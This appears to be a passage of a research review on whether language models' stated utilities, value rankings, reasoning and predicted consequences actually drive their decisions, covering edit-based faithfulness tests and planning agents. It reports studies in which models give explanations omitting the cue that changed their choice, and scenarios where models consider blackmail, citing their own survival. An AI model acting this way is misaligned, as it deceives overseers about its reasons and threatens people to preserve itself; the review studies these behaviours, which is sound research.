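A utility function that predicts a model's choices between outcomes might not predict what the model does when it can bring those outcomes about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities with the Thurstonian method, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical failure reports for a contest. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality.

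Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

The models could have done better, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The consequences of winning could also affect the work. If winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred that entry to one with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed refusals. But developers had probably trained all the models to avoid these harmful causes, so this effect doesn't depend on a particular model's utilities.

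Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a preference motivates a model. Their result is about writing quality, and they didn't test the most capable models. They also cite earlier work in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a contrary case, in which models' persistence at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Utilities can thus match some kinds of behaviour, but researchers have to check each kind separately.

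### Professed values and choices in dilemmas

A model can rank general values, such as privacy and truthfulness, instead of scoring outcomes. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared such rankings with models' choices. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, covering every pair of 16 values in five wordings. The models also faced 3,000 dilemmas from the AIRiskDilemmas collection. In one, an AI system must decide whether to report that another has falsified its results, even though the report would halt promising trials for dying patients.

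Each time a model chose an action in a dilemma, the researchers counted a win for the values behind it over the values behind the alternative. They turned the wins into a ranking with the Elo system used to rate chess players. The correlation between this ranking and the one the model gave when asked was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in the ranking based on their choices.

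With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings would often produce correlations of this size, and only correlations beyond about ±0.5 would be surprising. The results therefore show that the professed rankings didn't predict the choices, but they don't show that the models act against what they profess.

The ranking from the dilemmas is also indirect evidence of the models' reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values that supported it. People who checked 150 of the dilemmas mostly agreed with the labels, but a model may have chosen an action for some other reason. Privacy violation was one of seven risky behaviours that the researchers built into the dilemmas, so a model that avoids risky actions in general would push privacy up the ranking without giving it any special weight.

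Abstract rankings also leave out how much is at stake. Someone can sincerely rank protecting people above privacy and still refuse to publish thousands of medical records to prevent one minor injury. A utility function could represent both attitudes, because it scores specific outcomes.

A similar problem affects *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025). The researchers asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then gave them concrete cases. If a model endorses a principle in every wording but follows it in only six of ten cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out.

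Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but wouldn't swerve a car into two people to save five. A person could consistently accept one death but not two to save five. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, so the model's answer doesn't show what it prefers itself.

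The follow-up to that question is better evidence against a stated reason. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner for a man called Peter and the richer one for a woman called Kate, although the options had the same incomes and descriptions of looks in both cases. When the researchers asked why, its answer included compatibility and stability but not gender. This single example shows how a sensible account of someone's priorities can omit the fact that changed the choice.

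The measured gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AIRiskDilemmas comparison with 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". When only the abstract questions allowed these neutral answers, the correlation between professed values and choices rose for many models, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers discarded the neutral answers, so the professed ranking rested on comparisons where the model chose one value over the other. A forced answer to "privacy or care?" may often be as arbitrary as Grok's choice of the first label.

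When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below. Some models avoided nearly every choice, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. The low correlations in this version therefore reflect missing preferences more than conflicting ones.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If the ranking could guide the model's choices, this should have made the two match more closely. It did for a few models, but the match got worse for many, including all those in the Claude family. So even the rankings that predict choices fairly well may not produce them.

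### Which scores can explain which choices

Utilities fitted to choices are most useful for explaining further choices of the same kind. If a model's earlier answers rank a carbon tax above a tax cut, and it then picks the carbon tax from a pair it hasn't seen, the choice fits a stable pattern. The ranking doesn't justify a claim about how many lives the model would trade, because the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on the wording of the questions. It also doesn't predict how hard the model will work for the outcome it prefers.

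Dollar values that vary with the question can still support a decision if they all lead to the same choice. In the flight example, the model values A at $40 to $80 more than B, depending on the question. If A costs $30 more, A is the better choice at either value, and if it costs $100 more, B is. If A costs $60 more, the two values lead to different choices, and a system that recommends a flight should tell the customer so. A developer can find such cases by asking the model for the same difference in two ways.

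A stated ranking of abstract values is the weakest explanation of a particular choice. In the dilemma about falsified results, a useful explanation would need scores for the specific outcomes, such as patients losing a treatment and doctors relying on false data. If those scores favour reporting the fraud and the model reports it, the scores are consistent with the choice but may not have contributed to it.

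## Changing the stated intermediate output to see whether the decision changes

A model that treats everyone with a fever can still state a probability that agrees with its decision, because the fever can also raise that probability. A reader who checks only for agreement may not notice that the stated probability did not affect the decision.

A researcher can test whether a model's decision depends on its stated prediction by changing the prediction from 0.3 to 0.1, leaving the patient's record unchanged, and having the model decide again. A model that applies the threshold of 0.2 will now withhold treatment, while one that treats every fever will still treat. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly argues that checklists for grading medical reasoning verify what a model stated but not why, so testing faithfulness requires an intervention.

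Write $X$ for the input, $M$ for the intermediate output (here the 0.3) and $Y$ for the decision. The input can influence the decision along two paths:

$$X \rightarrow M \rightarrow Y \qquad\qquad X \rightarrow Y$$

Normally $M$ and $Y$ both vary with $X$, so an observer can't tell whether $X$ affected $Y$ through $M$ or directly. An edit sets $M$ while $X$ stays the same. If $Y$ then changes by more than chance would explain, $M$ must have affected it. A model can also use both paths, for example by applying the threshold to adults but treating every infant.

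### From unmentioned cues to edited reasoning

The first well-known tests changed the input. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models rationalise answers influenced by a biasing cue without mentioning the cue. In a later version of this test, the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes cases where such a hint changes the answer while the written reasoning stays nearly the same, which suggests that the hint affected the answer directly rather than through the written reasoning.

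A hint can also influence the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written when given a hint and copied it into a prompt without the hint. The model then gave the hinted answer more often, and the effect usually grew gradually as they copied more sentences. The reasoning affected the answer, but it was a poor explanation because it left out the hint that had biased it.

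Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). If the answer stays the same without most of the reasoning, the model probably didn't need it. Some of these results are hard to interpret because the reasoning is free text. One wrong sentence may not matter to the conclusion, so nobody can say for certain what the answer should become.

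### Edits that imply a particular answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate output into the decision. The models graded chemistry answers with a true-or-false rubric, checked claims by answering yes-or-no questions, checked statements about a table by writing a query, and predicted the output of short Python programs by writing down each variable's value line by line.

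After a model had written its intermediate output and its decision, the researchers replaced the intermediate output and had the model give only the decision again. If the original was correct, they made what they call a counterfactual edit, introducing an error that implied a different decision. If the original was wrong, they substituted the correct version.

In one chemistry question, students had to explain why removing silicon's fifth electron takes far more energy than removing its fourth. The rubric had eight items, and the grade was the number of items marked true. For one student, Qwen3-8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false, the model gave a 6.

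For another student, the model marked four checklist items true but gave a 6, the grade that the paper says this checklist supports. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, which had two true items, the model gave a 2. The new grade followed from its checklist, although the original grade had not.

The researchers compute two main scores. Let $C(m)$ be the decision that the rule gives for an intermediate output $m$, and let an asterisk mark the edited version and the decision that follows it:

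$$F_{\text{before}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[y_i=C(m_i)\big] \qquad F_{\text{both}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[y_i=C(m_i)\ \text{and}\ y_i^*=C(m_i^*)\big]$$

The first score is the share of cases where the decision follows from the model's own intermediate output. The second is the share where the decision follows from the intermediate output both before and after the edit. The first student's case counts towards both scores, and the second student's counts towards neither.

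The second score can't exceed the first, and counting mistakes also lower it. A model that always relied on its rubric but miscounted one time in ten would score 0.90 before the edit and, if its mistakes were independent, 0.81 for consistency both before and after. A drop between the two scores may therefore come partly from miscounting rather than from ignoring the edit. The table also gives the score after the edit alone and the share of initially consistent cases that stayed consistent. All figures are averages over the 12 models.

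| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both | Share that stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 72% |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Table checking | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 75% |
| Code tracing | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 49% |

For fact-checking, Somov and colleagues report a drop from about 0.72 to 0.49, which matches the average that excludes the largest model, Qwen3-235B. On table checking, the models often contradicted their own queries before any edits were made, probably because it is hard to work out a query's result without running it on a computer.

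### Rubrics that models need and traces they can bypass

Larger models followed edited rubrics more often. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave the grade implied by the edited rubric in 21% to 40% of cases, and the four largest did so in 77% to 86%. The models graded poorly without a rubric, so they could not easily grade well by ignoring it.

A code trace is easier to bypass. Suppose a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace gives $y=4$ and the output is 8. If the trace is changed to $y=7$, the output should be 14, but a model that works directly from the code will still answer 8. Qwen3-235B's answers followed from its own traces in 74% of cases, but from both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. In the Qwen family, the gap between these two scores was 13 percentage points for the smallest model and 58 for the largest. Size doesn't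 fully explain the gap, because the largest Llama model followed edited traces more often than the smaller ones did.

These are open models from families that newer models have since overtaken, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Some failures may also be unrelated to faithfulness. Under the most forceful instructions, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on fact-checking was 0.00, far worse than guessing between two verdicts, so the program that extracted the answers probably couldn't parse them.

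### When ignoring an edit is good sense

A careful grader who receives a rubric with an obvious mistake should not just add up the marks. In the code example, the function returns 8. The standard prompt didn't tell the models that anyone might alter their work, and they couldn't object because they could write only the final answer.

If models ignored edits because they recognised them as errors, they should have followed corrections more readily than counterfactual edits. Somov and colleagues generally found that models followed corrections less readily, most clearly in chemistry grading and table checking. This counts against the objection, but not decisively, because the researchers corrected only intermediate outputs that a model had got wrong. These were probably harder cases, and a model that had misread a student's answer might have taken the correction for a mistake.

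Instructions provide a better test. One prompt warned that someone might have altered the structured reasoning and asked the model to prioritize that reasoning over the original input. A stronger version called the reasoning "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The researchers report limited and inconsistent improvements, which is accurate for the two 8-billion-parameter models they highlight. But several larger models responded well on fact-checking. The share of verdicts that followed the edited checklist rose from 60% to 84% for Qwen3-32B and from 74% to 85% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of their earlier failures to follow the edits may therefore have been reasonable responses to an unexplained contradiction. That is a poor explanation for Qwen3-235B's failures on code tracing, where the instructions hardly changed its results.

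Another solution is to let the model openly disagree with the edit. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly after researchers insert an error into their reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) therefore counts an edit as influential if it changes either the answer or the position taken in the reasoning. It also requires the whole output to be consistent. A model can pass by explaining why it rejects the edit, but it fails if it keeps its answer without comment when the edited reasoning supports a different one.

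### Handing the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues also had eight models pass the intermediate output to a program that applied the rule, and counted the program's result as the decision. DeLLMa similarly leaves the final calculation to ordinary code. In most cases the gap between the two scores fell below 0.03, but on chemistry grading it was still 0.26 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon 3 3B. The size of the reduction is uncertain for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking, because the paper gives two original gaps, 0.41 and 0.63.

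The researchers attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of applying the rule, but on code they conclude that the models had actively bypassed the trace. The tool can't separate these explanations because the model only has to copy what it was given, which removes both the calculation and the opportunity to bypass it.

Tool use also made the decisions less accurate on three of the four tasks. Average accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on table checking, from 0.59 to 0.50 on fact-checking and from 0.40 to 0.30 on code. A model that wrote a faulty query could still get the right answer by reading the table, unless it used the tool, because then the query determined the answer.

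### Training models to follow edits

The researchers also trained two models on pairs of responses to prefer the one that followed an edited intermediate output over the one that kept the original answer. For Qwen3-8B, the score for consistency both before and after an edit rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 0.03 or less on the first three tasks. Its larger gain on code, from 0.22 to 0.34, was about the size of the variation between training runs.

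On fact-checking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 after training, and its verdicts agreed with its own checklists 93% of the time, up from 72%. But its score for consistency before and after an edit changed little, from 0.31 to 0.29. Anyone who measured only agreement would have concluded that training had made the checklist a much better explanation of the verdict.

### Whether inserted text works like the model's own

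Models can sometimes detect that someone else wrote part of their response. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B could report inserted text that didn't match what it had been about to write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists cues that reveal such text, including an unfamiliar style and reasoning that contradicts the final answer. A changed "true" or "false" in a rubric has no unusual style, but it can still contradict the student's answer.

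Macar and colleagues tested how much the source of inserted text matters to its effect on a decision. In scenarios where a model considers blackmailing someone or exposing wrongdoing, they inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other reasoning texts had little effect on the decision. They then had the model generate new continuations of its own reasoning from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

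They used a similar method to test a stated motive. Before choosing blackmail, some models wrote that their own survival took precedence. The researchers regenerated the reasoning until it contained no such statements, and the decision hardly changed. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The statements about survival therefore probably did not explain the blackmail.

Text edits can also exaggerate how much a decision depends on the stated output. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with direct changes to a model's internal signals on simple lookup problems. About three quarters of the stated steps mattered by the internal test, but the text edits gave a higher figure in every condition. The model may attend to a new value even if it ignored the original. The size of an edit's effect can therefore overstate or understate how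 much the original number contributed.

### Editing the reasoning of newer models

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning switched on. The models had to archive log files without moving any that were locked. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. When the locked history kept its original reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. When it was given the reasoning from the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although the history still showed that the file was locked.

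When the researchers changed only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the conclusion or plan in the reasoning rather than the stated fact. Similarly, if a researcher changes a stated probability from 0.3 to 0.1 but leaves "so treatment is justified" in the text, the model may still choose treatment, even if the original 0.3 led to that conclusion.

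Changing a model's stated confidence can have a large effect on its decision. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let reasoning models either answer a question or call a tool for help. They inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of the model's reasoning, then let the model continue. Across nine open models and two tasks, tool use was typically 20.6 percentage points higher after the statement of doubt than after the statement of confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

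The models followed these sentences largely regardless of whether they needed help. Typically, only 42% of the changed decisions matched the model's ability to answer alone, 2 points more than if decisions had been changed at random. The wording can also affect decisions apart from the confidence it expresses. A neutral sentence usually had little effect, but it reduced Qwen3-32B's tool use by 31 points on one task.

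These results contrast with the weak effect of handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenarios, so how much an edit matters depends heavily on the decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that it also depends on the agent's confidence. The researchers inserted a sentence telling an agent on a grid that its second-choice move was correct. The more confident the agent already was in its first choice, the less often the sentence changed its action. So when an edit late in the reasoning doesn't change the decision, the model may have already made up its mind, partly because of the original number.

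### The missing test for probabilities and utilities

There seems to be no published experiment that changes the probabilities or utilities a model has stated and checks whether its decision switches when the arithmetic implies it should. The nearest test for probabilities is in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), which varied an earlier estimate of a patient's risk of needing a ventilator while keeping the current medical evidence the same. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points. But the outcome was another estimate rather than a treatment decision, and an increase of that size should change the decision only if it crosses the threshold for treatment. With a threshold of 20%, a rise from 10% to 36% should change the treatment, while a rise from 40% to 66% should not.

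*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* measured decisions after supplying probabilities, and the revealed costs changed. But it supplied only the true probability or the model's own estimate, and did not vary the number to find where the decision switched.

The nearest test for utilities is in *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra chose among four data-selection methods using a record of their past scores. Swapping the scores between methods changed about 81% of its choices, after a correction for random variation. Reordering the list while keeping each method with its score changed none. The model always chose the method with the highest average score.

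This shows that a strong model can use utility scores when it has little other information about the options. But the scores were records of past results, not the model's own judgements, and the model had no obvious way to bypass them. A model that reads a patient's full record could bypass its scores by deciding directly from the record.

A direct test could use the medical example, with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm. Researchers would let a model reason, state a probability and the penalty for a missed case, and then stop it just before it decides. They would edit the numbers as follows.

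| Edit | Probability | Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Decision if the model uses the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | Treat |
| Lower probability | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | Withhold treatment |
| Higher probability | 0.6 | 4 | 0.2 | Treat |
| Lower cost | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | Withhold treatment |
| Both changed | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | Treat |

The third row is a control. Raising the probability to 0.6 shouldn't change the decision, so if the model stops treating, it is reacting to the disruption rather than the value. By testing many patients and inserted probabilities, the researchers could find the probability at which the model switches and compare it with the threshold. If the model switches near 0.2 whatever the stated cost, the probability affects the decision but the stated cost doesn't.

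The edit would also have to remove any sentence that already draws a conclusion from the old numbers, and the model would need to be able to reject the new ones explicitly. To check whether inserting text the model didn't write distorts the result, the researchers could regenerate the reasoning until the model states 0.1 by itself. Those texts would differ from the original in more than the number, so this method tests the reasoning as a whole, and only the direct edit isolates the number. If both methods moved the decision across the same threshold, neither the inserted text nor the other differences in the reasoning could easily explain the result.

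## Predicted consequences in agents that plan

When an agent takes many actions, researchers can check its reasoning without editing it. If the agent writes down the result it expects from an action, they can compare that prediction with what happens next. Some agents also score the predicted results and take the action with the highest score, so the predictions and scores look like the reasons for the action.

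### From candidate actions to a choice

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early form of this planning, called Reasoning via Planning. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, a language model suggests possible moves and then, with a different prompt, predicts the arrangement after each move. A program scores the moves and explores sequences of them, returning most often to the promising ones. It then usually picks the sequence with the highest total score. With LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta, the method solved 64% of puzzles that needed two, four or six moves, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning almost always failed.

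The score for a move combines how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement meets with how likely the model was to suggest that move. A move can therefore get the highest score partly because the model was already likely to suggest it, and not only because of its predicted consequences.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, by Chen and Chen (2026), uses a current version of the loop in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step, the model suggests eight actions, and the program keeps the four distinct actions suggested most often. The model predicts what the game will show after each one. In a separate call, it rates each action from 1 to 9, given the history, the action and the prediction. The program takes the action with the highest rating, and the loop starts again from the game's real response.

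Other planners look several steps ahead. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) scores an action as

$$Q = r - \lambda + \gamma V$$

where $r$ is the predicted immediate reward, $\lambda$ a fixed penalty per step, $V$ the predicted value of the resulting state and $\gamma$ a discount on the future. With no immediate reward, a penalty of 0.1, a discount of 0.9 and a predicted value of 5, the score is 4.4. A reader can see that this score rests entirely on the model's estimate of the future.

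### Separating a wrong forecast from a wrong valuation

In one of Chen and Chen's examples, Llama 3.1 8B has to look at a CD under a desk lamp and is already standing at the garbage can that holds the CD. Without predictions, the model rates taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the garbage can, a useless move, at 6.82. After it predicts that going to the garbage can will reveal the CD, its rating for that move rises to 7.47, above its rating for taking the CD. The game's actual response to the move is "Nothing happens." When the researchers replaced the prediction with this response, the move's rating fell to 5.04.

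This comparison locates the mistake. Write $V(\hat{s})$ for the rating based on the predicted result, $V(s)$ for the rating based on the real one, and $v$ for what the action is really worth on the same scale. Then

$$V(\hat{s})-v=\underbrace{V(\hat{s})-V(s)}_{\text{forecast error}}+\underbrace{V(s)-v}_{\text{valuation error}}$$

In the example, the forecast error is 7.47 − 5.04 = 2.43. If the model had correctly predicted that nothing would happen and still rated the move at 7.47, the error would have been in the valuation, and a developer would have to fix the scoring rather than the forecast. The outcome of a single medical decision may take months to appear, but an agent's predictions can be compared with what happens at every step.

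In ordinary use, however, an agent learns only the result of the action it takes, so the predictions that led it to reject the other actions go unchecked. Chen and Chen could check all the predictions because they could replay the game.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) built an agent around these comparisons in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*. The agent improves the program that surrounds a language model, and before each trial it writes down the belief the trial depends on and the result it expects. On one set of research questions, it predicted that answering from a summary of the evidence would raise the success rate on long tasks by at least 10 percentage points. The change fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary also replaced answers that were already correct. The agent then restricted the summary to cases with no proper answer. Five more tasks succeeded and none broke,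 so the success rate rose from 45% to 57.5%.

The agent also records beliefs about the grader, since unreliable grading can make a trial appear to fail. On five benchmarks, it did 2 to 15 percentage points better on new tasks than a version without the written beliefs.

### Whether the predictions change the scores

In Chen and Chen's planner, the rating determines the action, but the prediction may contribute little to the rating because the model also receives the history and the candidate action. Chen and Chen measured the prediction's contribution by keeping the planner fixed and changing only the text about each candidate. They used 1,590 decisions with four candidates each, one of which was impossible to carry out, and used a conventional planning program to find the best action. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the planner chose the best action.

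| Text about each candidate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The model's own predictions, shuffled between candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The real result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The real result with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

The ratings depended on the text, since real results improved their accuracy and false ones reduced it. But the models' own predictions barely changed the ratings or their accuracy. Ratings given with and without predictions had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97.

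The larger models' predictions mostly repeated information that already affected the ratings. Qwen's predictions warned of the failure in 84% of decisions where it rated the impossible action lowest even without a prediction, compared with 62% of other decisions. The planner would usually have rejected the action without the warning, but someone who saw a correct warning, a low rating and a rejected action in the log might conclude that the warning caused the rejection. Llama's predictions failed for a different reason, because they described 86% of impossible actions as succeeding. Giving Qwen's predictions to Llama raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points.

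Predictions helped over whole games. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 games without them, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with real results. But when it went somewhere new because it had predicted that the object it needed was there, it was right only 32% of the time, twice the rate for first visits without predictions. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised success to 87.3%. The predictions therefore seem to work largely as reminders that keep the agent from searching the same places twice. They affect what the agent does, but a reader who took them for reliable forecasts would misunderstand why they help.

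### More candidates and a more misleading winner

Comparing more actions should help an agent find a better one, but it also gives the agent more chances to pick an action whose score is too high. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and the orders take effect together. On each movement turn, an agent considered several sets of orders. A small Qwen model, trained on 320,000 turns from human games, predicted the next board for each set. A program scored each predicted board by counting the supply centres (the territories players compete for) that the agent would own and adding 0.1 for each surviving unit. It then chose the set with the highest score.

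When the model also received the other players' orders, the agent won more supply centres as it considered more candidates. With ten candidates, it did nearly as well as an agent that used the game's own rules to predict the board. But a real player doesn't know those orders in advance, and without them, considering more candidates, up to 32, raised the predicted gain of the chosen orders but not the realised gain. Since a fixed rule scores each board, the widening gap between predicted and realised gain comes from the forecasts rather than the scoring.

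The model's predictions for different candidates probably assume different moves by the other players. In another test, the researchers changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the next board. A version of the model with less training predicted a difference in 51.5% of these cases, compared with 33.1% when it had the other players' orders. A candidate can therefore get a high score because its prediction happened to assume careless play by an opponent.

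Longer plans succeeded much less often in the real game than the models predicted. The researchers counted a plan as successful if the agent still had at least its initial number of supply centres after ten turns. Plans made inside the less trained model succeeded 82.8% of the time in that model, but only 41.2% of the time when the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 83.6% and 39.8%. Replaying fixed orders is a harsh test, because they can't respond to surprises. But when the small model had the other players' orders, success fell only from 55.8% to 50.8%, so most of the overstatement seems to come from not knowing what the other players will do.

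### Why unbiased scores still overstate the winner

This overstatement can occur even if every score is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each score is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher score is 6 in three cases out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse.

The winning action's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best action. If the scores are unbiased, the truly best action's score equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the winner's true value. So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and it is higher if errors sometimes change which action wins. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that this overstatement is at least as large as the expected regret, the average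 value lost by not choosing the best action.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. The table covers the case where all the actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Number of candidates | Average overstatement of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.07 |

If scores typically miss by 2 points, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good actions will look about 3.5 points better than it is. Errors that all the candidates share don't add to this, because they don't affect which action scores highest. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the overstatement is half as large.

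Real differences between the actions also reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the option with the highest estimate is overstated by 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported, and it is the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by three standard deviations, the overstatement is 0.07 standard deviations.

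A score can therefore determine which action the agent chooses and still be an inaccurate measure of how good that action is. One remedy is to move every score towards the average. Suppose the true values of possible actions are normally distributed around 5, and the errors in the scores are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The best estimate is then halfway between the score and 5, so a score of 7 becomes 6. If all the scores are equally reliable, their ranking doesn't change, so the agent takes the same action but reports a more realistic value for it.

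Selection also makes prediction errors harder to diagnose. A developer who compares predicted and actual results only for chosen actions will find that the predictions were too optimistic on average, even if they are unbiased across all actions. Trying some actions at random would show whether the predictions are too optimistic in general or only for the actions the model chooses.

### Agents that read predictions and decide for themselves

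Many agents can consult a simulator but can also ignore it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept both images and text. In four kinds of task, including crossing a frozen lake without falling in and moving objects with a robot arm, the agents could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. Because the copy was exact, the predictions were correct, and any failure to benefit had to come from how the agents used them or from drawbacks of requesting them. The table gives the results for six of the models, which are now old.

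| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

The agents used simulation even less when they answered questions about images, where a video generator supplied imagined views. Seven of the nine models used it for fewer than 10% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it.

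Qian and colleagues report that agents misused the predictions about 15% of the time. They also describe agents overriding a simulation with overconfident reasoning, but give no rate for this. Requiring agents to simulate before acting reduced performance further. Agents also succeeded less often on tasks where they called the simulator more, though harder tasks may prompt more calls. In the procedure the paper describes, each simulation uses one of a limited number of steps, which leaves the agent fewer chances to act. This could explain part of Llama 4 Maverick's drop in performance, but the results don't separate this effect from poor use of the predictions.

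*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, by Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), suggests that agents can benefit from information other than predicted consequences. Their agents could test an action in a simulator, and could also query the simulator for beliefs about the present, such as where a mug might be. This improved performance in text games where part of the environment was out of view. Similarly, a driver about to change lanes needs to know that the blind spot is unchecked, which a few simulated lane changes might not reveal because they could all happen to be safe. Kumar and colleagues built the beliefs by hand from the games' rules, so learned beliefs might help less.

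An agent that reads a forecast can reject one that looks too good, whereas a program that always takes the highest score will act on it. But the freedom to ignore predictions also makes the agent's actions harder to explain. If the simulator correctly shows that a step leads into a hole in the ice and the agent takes the step anyway, the log contains an accurate prediction that doesn't explain the action. Even if the agent steps aside, it may have done so without using the prediction.

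When a program chooses the action from the scores, the scores explain that last step, but some programs skip the scoring in certain cases. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), if the prediction for any candidate is unusable, the agent takes the action it had ranked first. A log should therefore record which procedure chose each action.

An agent can also compute a choice without writing a prediction. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) trains a model to score candidate programs directly, without first describing what they will do. This made three agents that write machine-learning programs 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, with similar or better results. The score still determines which program the agent runs, and a developer can compare the score with the actual result. But without a predicted outcome, a wrong score doesn't show whether the model misjudged what the program would do or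 how much that result was worth.

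## What the network's internal activity shows about stated beliefs and values

When a model chooses without writing a prediction, the only record of the computation behind its choice is inside the network. Even when a model writes down its reasons, its answers alone can't show how it reached a decision, so researchers also examine its internal activity.

### Reading activations and changing them

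A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Nobody designed these numbers to be readable, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

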